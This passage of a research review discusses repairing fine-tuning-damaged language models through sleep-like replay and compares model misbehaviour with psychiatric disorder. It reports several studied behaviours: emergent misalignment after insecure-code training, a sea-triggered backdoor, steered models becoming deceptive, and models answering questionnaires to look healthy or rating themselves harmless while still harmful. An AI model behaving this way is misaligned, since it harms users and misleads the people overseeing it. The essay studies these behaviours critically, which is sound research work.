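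The last term is large when the output changes sharply with small changes in the input. Training on noisy inputs therefore favours a smoother function, which often does better on new examples.

Some writers use Hoel's idea to defend hallucination in language models. EUSci's essay *The Hallucinating Machine* (2026) suggests that invented facts may come from the same dynamics that make dreams useful. *Dreaming Is Not a Bug* (2026) reports that a model's language became more poetic under dream-like conditions, but these included high randomness and explicit permission to depart from the facts, so the result is not surprising. It also doesn't concern misaligned behaviour.

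Emergent misalignment is also nearly the opposite of overfitting. A model trained on insecure code generalises too widely, from programming to marriage and money, so noise that helped it generalise might spread the harmful lesson further. Hoel's idea fits conditional misalignment better, because there the model has tied its good behaviour too closely to the kind of prompt used in the good examples. In Mai and Kaczér's experiments, adding a mild form of noise, unrelated everyday sentences, to the good examples reduced that problem considerably.

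### Language models that sleep

In *Language Models Need Sleep*, Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) built a two-stage sleep phase into language models. Some layers of their model update often and others rarely. In the first stage, memory consolidation, the model adds a few new weights to a slower layer before a faster layer's knowledge is at risk of being overwritten. It trains these weights so that the updated model imitates the model from before the update.

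The second stage is dreaming. The model reads a passage and writes several texts based on it, while a random, often irrelevant part of the network also contributes. It keeps the texts that would change its weights most, plus a few random ones, and trains a separate copy of itself on each. The model is rewarded for a text if the copy trained on it does better on the task, so it learns to write more useful texts.

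The researchers then asked the model questions about the passages without showing them again. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after it had learned one passage or 200.

| Method | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No training on the passages | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| Fine-tuning without dreaming | 33.4 | 32.0 |
| SEAL, an earlier method that also trains on self-written text | 46.7 | 43.2 |
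| Full sleep | 48.9 | 46.2 |
| Full sleep without the random part of the network | 48.0 | 44.7 |
| Full sleep without dreaming | 35.7 | 36.2 |

*Discovery by Dreaming* (2026) interprets the drop in performance without dreaming as consistent with the view that an offline phase must transform memories, not just rehearse them. The evidence for this is thin. Removing the dreaming stage eliminates all the self-written text, so the experiment doesn't compare altered memories with faithful ones. The random part of the network, the most dream-like ingredient, added only 0.9 to 1.5 points. SEAL did nearly as well without a sleep phase.

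Zou made the missing comparison, using an agent built on Claude Opus 5.5. The agent had ten simulated days of conversation, each about 130,000 tokens long. Every night it rewrote a limited text memory from the day's transcript. In some runs, Zou first corrupted between 5% and 40% of the messages. One kind of corruption mostly changed details to plausible wrong ones, and the other inserted passages or words from *Moby-Dick*.

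No kind or amount of corruption improved on faithful replay by more than the normal variation between runs. With a faithful transcript, the agent correctly answered 76% of questions about earlier conversations. Changing details in 40% of messages lowered this to 60%, while the same amount of corruption with text from *Moby-Dick* left it at 76%. Without the nightly rewrite, the agent answered 14% correctly.

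Hoel's main prediction concerns new situations, so Zou also tested whether the agent applied what it had learned. For example, if a user only ever has about 15 minutes at a time, a good assistant would split a new task into short parts. On tasks unlike the original conversations, the agent used 53% of such facts after faithful replay and 36–44% after corrupted replay. Zou tested only 12 facts in each of three conversation histories and the results varied widely, so the test could have missed a small benefit from corruption.

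The two kinds of corruption failed for different reasons. In one run with *Moby-Dick*, the agent's memory contained 112 notes marking material as corrupted and no text from the novel. The agent stored plausible errors as facts, often even when another message contained the right answer. Zou acknowledges that this is not a fair test of Hoel's hypothesis. Opus 5.5 had already been trained on enough text to recognise a stray page of *Moby-Dick*, and its weights never changed, so nothing in the experiment could overfit in the usual sense. Zou plans to fine-tune a small model on clean and corrupted days, which would be a better test.

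### Whether replay could restore values

All these studies measure memory or skill, such as recognising digits and answering questions about a passage. Good results on such tests don't imply that honesty or refusals would return. Epifano's damaged models, for example, gave bad medical advice even though they had kept their medical knowledge.

Replay is also meant to preserve both the old task and the new one. That would suit a firm whose model has learned a useful task but lost some refusals. After training on insecure code, however, the new task is itself harmful, and a model that retained both could be helpful in chat and malicious in code. Dubiński and colleagues got roughly that result by mixing good chats with insecure code.

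The timing of a sleep phase also matters, because it reinforces whatever the model's weights produce at the time. Behrouz and colleagues' consolidation stage copies the model as it was just before an update. Running it before harmful training might help to preserve the assistant persona, but running it afterwards would preserve the damage, as would training a damaged model on its own answers.

Tadros and colleagues' method is more promising in this respect, because it recovered tasks that the network no longer performed at all. They used it on small image classifiers, and it is unclear whether it would work in a large language model. To test this, researchers could take a model that had lost refusals through harmless fine-tuning and give it a sleep phase with no safety examples. They would then measure harmful compliance, mistaken refusals and the skill learned in fine-tuning. They would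 also need a control model with its weights randomly shrunk by the same amount, since Bazhenov and colleagues found that sleep weakens most connections. If refusals returned after the sleep phase but not in the control, they must have come from something still stored in the damaged weights.

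## The comparison with psychiatric disorder

A psychiatric disorder is a more natural comparison than a dream for a model damaged by fine-tuning, because a dream ends by itself, while a disorder can last for years and return after a treatment that seemed to work. Some researchers have only borrowed psychiatry's vocabulary for such models. Others have looked inside models for the processes that psychiatrists think cause disorders in people.

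### Treatment instead of a reset

Behzadan, Munir and Yampolskiy (2018), in *A Psychopathological Approach to Safety Engineering in AI and AGI*, proposed that engineers model harmful behaviour in AI as psychological disorder. Many of their examples concern reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error which actions earn rewards. Such an agent might become addicted to an easy source of reward that works against its long-term goals. It might also develop something like depression after a run of very negative rewards.

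They argue for treatment because resetting an agent is not always feasible and treatment can preserve the useful things it has learned. The reasons for repairing a fine-tuned model are much the same. They suggest two treatments. Correctional training, which they compare to behavioural therapy, gives the agent new experiences in a controlled setting. The other, which they compare to medication, manipulates the agent's reward signals from outside.

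Correctional training closely resembles re-alignment. The medication idea fits chat models less well, because they normally receive no rewards while in use, so changing their rewards would mean retraining them. Steering may be a closer match to medication, since it changes the model's internal state only while someone applies it. Behzadan and colleagues warn that deleting harmful experiences from an agent's memory could make the agent worse. They offer a research agenda without experiments, so it remains open whether thinking about disorders leads to better repairs than ordinary engineering does.

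### Thirty-two machine disorders

*Psychopathia Machinalis* (Watson and Hessami, 2025) is the sort of diagnostic manual proposed in 2018. It describes 32 dysfunctions in seven groups, ranging from failures of knowledge, such as inventing facts, to failures of value, such as discarding human ethics. Watson and Hessami stress that the comparison is an analogy and that they are not claiming machines suffer.

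Each entry in Watson and Hessami's manual has an English and a Latin name, diagnostic criteria, presumed causes, a human counterpart and possible remedies. In Personality Inversion, or *Persona Inversio Maligna*, a malicious "evil twin" of the usual persona emerges. Watson and Hessami attribute it to adversarial role play and to stories about evil twins in the training data. They expect it to appear when triggered and to worsen if reinforced. They based the manual on published research and reported incidents, so such prognoses are informed guesses.

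The category Personality Inversion in *Psychopathia Machinalis* would describe emergent misalignment fairly well, but the paper lists a similar case under Memetic Autoimmune Disorder. An AI with this disorder mistakes its own components or training for something hostile and tries to reject them. In the case described, someone had fine-tuned GPT-4o on poisoned data, after which it gave instructions it would previously have refused. Nothing in the description suggests that GPT-4o was rejecting its own components or training, and a developer who accepted the diagnosis might look for the wrong cause.

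The manual also proposes "therapeutic robopsychological alignment", which adapts five kinds of human therapy.

| Human therapy | Proposed equivalent for a model |
|---|---|
| Cognitive behavioural therapy | Find contradictions in its written reasoning and train it on corrected versions |
| Psychodynamic therapy | Use its reasoning and internal activity to find hidden goals or conflicts |
| Narrative therapy | Correct false beliefs about its own history and purpose |
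| Motivational interviewing | Ask questions that expose gaps between its stated values and its behaviour |
| Internal family systems | Treat it as several conflicting parts and reconcile them |

Watson and Hessami's only experiment tested the labels, not any of these therapies. Twelve colleagues read 20 short accounts of incidents and chose one of three diagnoses for each. On average, 83.8% of their answers matched the most popular choice, compared with about 48% expected from random guessing. People can evidently apply the labels fairly consistently, but that doesn't show that each label corresponds to a distinct condition. One of the incidents was an ordinary software bug, a caching fault that showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's chats.

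Epifano tested something close to the first therapy, without calling it that, by training a damaged model on corrected versions of its bad medical answers. This removed most of the model's misalignment. Motivational interviewing is less promising for a model damaged by fine-tuning, because questions in a conversation don't change the weights. Any benefit would disappear in the next conversation unless someone also trained the model on the results.

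### Symptoms that sustain one another

*Emergence of Psychopathological Computations in Large Language Models* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) makes the stronger claim that models can run some of the same processes as a disordered mind. (This is a different team from the one that patched models that had lost their refusals.) The paper starts from the network theory of psychopathology, in which symptoms cause one another. Guilt may lead to low mood, low mood to hopelessness, and hopelessness to more guilt. Such a loop can keep the symptoms going after the event that set them off has passed.

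The researchers chose six symptoms of depression and six of mania, in opposing pairs such as low self-esteem and grandiosity. They trained a sparse autoencoder on sentences labelled with these symptoms, so that one feature would respond to each symptom. They could then measure a symptom in a model's internal state, or strengthen it by steering. They tested twelve open models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families.

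To look for loops, the researchers asked each model the same 30 questions in each of 50 rounds, including "Are you generally sad and depressed?" Before answering a question, the model read its previous answers to the other 29 but not to that one, so it couldn't simply copy itself. For the first 25 rounds, the researchers strengthened one symptom while the model answered the few questions about it. They then stopped strengthening it and watched for another 25 rounds.

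Steering Qwen3-32B to strengthen one symptom of depression activated the others. The symptoms of mania spread in the same way, but the links between the two groups were much weaker. Many of the symptoms persisted after the steering stopped. Both effects were stronger in larger models. Steering also changed behaviour in simulated conversations and games. A model with a strengthened negativity bias, for example, cooperated less and became more aggressive, deceptive and avoidant.

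The team then tested whether a model in this state would resist correction. They showed the models earlier answers that expressed either several linked symptoms or mainly one, and added an instruction, for example to respond "in a normal and neutral way". The instruction reduced the symptoms less when several were active together. Larger models followed it better overall, but they also showed a larger difference between the two conditions.

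These loops run through text. The weights never change, and only the model's written answers carry over from one round to the next. This matters a great deal for recovery, because a new conversation would end the loop, as it ends persona drift. The prompt also invites the model to take on a character, since it describes the model as an AI agent capable of subjective experience and tells it to describe that experience. After reading 29 gloomy answers under its own name, the model may give another just to stay in character.

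Lee and colleagues consider a similar objection, that the models were only keeping their answers coherent. They reply that a history dominated by one symptom is more coherent than a history with several, so it should have been harder to correct, but in the larger models it was easier. This reply is not fully convincing, because someone who is sad, guilty and pessimistic is a more believable character than someone who answers every question by talking about guilt. A model that was staying in character might therefore also be harder to correct when the symptoms are linked.

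### What a loop would predict about recovery

A simplified version of the theory makes its predictions clearer. Let $a_t$ be the list of symptom strengths in round $t$, $W$ the strengths of the links between them, and $u_t$ any push from outside:

$$a_{t+1} = W a_t + u_t$$

Suppose there are only two symptoms, and each passes a share $w$ of its strength to the other in every round. Once the outside push stops, a share $w^k$ of the original strength remains after $k$ rounds. If $w$ is 1, the symptoms never fade, but if $w$ is 0.99, about 78% of their strength remains after 25 rounds and only 8% after 250. We therefore cannot tell from symptoms that persist for 25 rounds whether a model is trapped or slowly recovering.

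If a model is trapped in such a loop, removing the original cause will not help, and suppressing one symptom will help only briefly, because the others will reactivate it. Suppressing all the symptoms for a short time could have a lasting effect, because none would be left to reactivate the others. The links between symptoms would remain in the weights, so a similar cause could restart the loop.

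Lee and colleagues did not test whether brief suppression has a lasting effect, and the other evidence is indirect. In Ding and colleagues' coding sessions, the effect of one short reminder lasted through 20 more exchanges. That fits the prediction, but the reminder was still in the context. Lu and colleagues found that a model's position on the Assistant Axis depended mostly on the user's latest message, which suggests that such loops are weak in ordinary conversation. Unlike real users, who change the subject, Lee's team kept asking the same 30 questions.

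The theory explains less about harmful fine-tuning, because the misbehaviour can appear in the first reply of a conversation, before any loop through earlier answers could start.

### Chatbots as therapy clients

For *When AI Takes the Couch* (2025), Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues acted as therapists, with ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini as their clients, for up to four weeks. They began with questions that human therapists ask about early life, relationships and fears. They then gave the models more than twenty questionnaires, mostly psychiatric, either one item at a time or as a whole. The table shows how four scores differed between the two methods for ChatGPT with extended thinking, Grok 4 Expert and Gemini 3.0 Pro.

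| Questionnaire and maximum score | Human cut-off | ChatGPT (items → whole) | Grok (items → whole) | Gemini (items → whole) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety, 21 | 10 (moderate) | 12 → 0 | 7 → 0 | 15 → 19 |
| Postnatal depression, 30 | 10 | 15 → 0 | 10 → 0 | 22 → 16 |
| Autism, 50 | 32 | 31 → 13 | 25 → 24 | 38 → 33 |
| Dissociation, 100 | 30 | 23 → 0 | 0 → 32 | 88 → 54 |

When ChatGPT and Grok were given a whole questionnaire, they often recognised it and chose answers that indicated good health. Gemini scored above all four cut-offs whether it was given the whole questionnaire or one item at a time. Results also differed between versions of ChatGPT, and the faster "instant" version scored 0 for both anxiety and depression even when asked one item at a time. Anthropic's Claude refused to play the client or to answer as though the questionnaires described an inner life.

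Gemini and Grok also produced elaborate stories about their training. Gemini's responses compared reinforcement learning to strict parents and its safety corrections to "algorithmic scar tissue". Khadangi and colleagues call the overall pattern synthetic psychopathology. They argue that the pattern is more than role play because the stories stayed consistent over dozens of questions, matched the questionnaire scores and differed between models, but they do not claim that the models suffer.

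The obvious explanation is that the models were imitating therapy clients from their training data, which includes therapy blogs and trauma memoirs. The researchers themselves say it would be surprising if a model could not produce a plausible client. *Chatbots in therapy*, a news summary, reports the same explanation from other experts. Imitation would also account for much of the consistency. The models filled in the questionnaires as the same client who had just described shame and fear, so high scores for both were to be expected. The study had no comparison group of models that answered the questionnaires without therapy first. The differences between models show that training affects how readily a model accepts the role, but not that the distress exists outside it.

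### What a serious comparison requires

*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) sets out three conditions for learning about a human disorder from a machine. Researchers must show that a particular history changed the machine, which they can do by comparing it with an identical copy without that history. They must also rule out explanations that involve no process shared with people. Finally, they must show that the change fits one theory of the human disorder better than rival theories.

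When a language model appears to have psychiatric symptoms, the most important explanation to rule out is that it is extrapolating from text about people. In an earlier experiment, GPT-4 scored higher on an anxiety questionnaire after reading about a traumatic event, and its score fell after it read a relaxation text. Schulz and Scheuber asked three models from other developers to predict how a person would score after reading the same texts. All three predicted the direction and size of both changes. The earlier experiment therefore cannot show whether GPT-4 had something like anxiety, because familiarity with human writing would produce the same scores.

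Such a forecast is impossible when training has changed the weights, since there is no text in the prompt for another model to read. Schulz and Scheuber instead suggest a "told copy", which is the original model with the training examples, or a description of them, placed in its context. For the insecure-code experiment, researchers would show the original GPT-4o some of the insecure code and then ask it the usual eight questions. If the copy became as malicious as the fine-tuned model, the fine-tuned model's behaviour would be indistinguishable from what a description alone can produce. If it did not, and the copy had shown on another task that it could use such a description, training must have added something.

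The third condition is the hardest to meet, as the history of learned helplessness shows. Animals that receive shocks they can't control later fail to escape shocks even when they could. For decades, psychologists thought the animals had learned that their actions were useless. Under a second theory, passivity is the default and animals with control learn to overcome it. Both theories predicted the same behaviour, but an experiment separated them by silencing part of the prefrontal cortex in rats that could stop the shocks. Those rats later became as passive as rats that had never had control, which supported the second theory.

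Schulz and Scheuber applied their conditions to 43 published studies. Eleven fully met the first condition and 25 partly met it. No study of a model trained on text ruled out extrapolation. Three studies tested a psychiatric theory against competing theories, without a clear result. Two language models coded the studies and no person checked their coding, so the exact counts are uncertain. One of the 43 studies was Schulz's own, and it did not meet all three conditions either.

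By these standards, the therapy-client study is weak because it has no control copy of the model that skipped the therapy. The study of symptom loops gives much stronger evidence of causation, since steering changes the model's internal state without changing the question. But after the steering stops, the effect continues only through the answers the model has already written, and another model could probably predict how someone who had given those answers would continue.

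The loop study also did not test whether symptoms cause one another or all come from a single underlying state, such as a gloomy persona. Lee's team strengthened symptoms but did not try suppressing them one at a time. If symptoms cause one another, suppressing one should weaken the rest. If they all come from a single state, the others should stay largely unchanged.

### Where the comparison fits

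Psychiatrists often judge a patient against how that person functioned before the illness. For a damaged model, the equivalent baseline is the original checkpoint, which researchers can still examine directly. But the original is not necessarily healthy. Gemma 4 31B, for example, was often deceptive before the damage.

The distinction between remission and cure is probably the most useful part of the comparison. A patient in remission has few or no symptoms but may still be vulnerable to the illness. Huang and colleagues' re-aligned models were in remission, because they behaved well but relapsed faster. A cure would have to meet the strictest standard of recovery, which requires the repaired model to be no easier to damage than the original.

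Psychiatry also distinguishes a disorder from a drug-induced state, partly by whether the symptoms outlast the drug. Persona drift resembles the drug-induced state, since it normally ends when the conversation does. Emergent misalignment is more like the disorder, because it outlasts the training that caused it.

Relapse triggered by a cue is an imperfect comparison. A recovered patient and a repaired model can both go wrong after a reminder of the original harm, but a person's relapse can continue long after the reminder has gone. The poisonous-recipe model misbehaved when a prompt mentioned the sea and answered normally otherwise.

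Lack of insight, when patients do not recognise that they are ill, has only a partial counterpart in language models. GPT-4.1 nano correctly rated itself as harmful before one repair, but afterwards it rated itself as nearly harmless while its output was still harmful. ChatGPT's healthy answers to questionnaires it recognised look less like lack of insight and more like the answers of a patient who knows what the doctor wants to hear.

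### Where it breaks down

A developer who kept a model's original checkpoint can reload it in minutes, but nobody can restore a patient to an exact earlier state. A developer can also try ten repairs on identical copies of the model, deliberately try to make each copy relapse, and keep the best one. A psychiatrist can't test treatments this way, because the patient can't be copied and the psychiatrist has to avoid making them worse.

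Clinical questionnaires are another weak point, because researchers validated them on people. The cut-off of 10 on the depression scale in the table was meant for women who had recently given birth. Khadangi and colleagues accept that applying such cut-offs to a chatbot is only a metaphor. To treat a score as more than a metaphor, Schulz and Scheuber would want evidence that answers to the items correlate in models as they do in people, and that the score matches the model's behaviour.

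A diagnosis in people also normally requires distress or impairment. Behzadan and colleagues list deviance, distress, dysfunction and danger as common signs of disorder. A model with emergent misalignment clearly shows deviance and danger. The evidence for dysfunction is mixed, since Costa and Vicente's damaged models became less consistent but showed no detectable drop in general knowledge. None of these studies establishes distress. Lee's and Khadangi's teams both say that their results do not show that models suffer, and Schulz and Scheuber leave aside whether a machine can be harmed at all. In this research, a model counts as "damaged" when it no longer does what its developer intended, which would not be enough to diagnose a person.
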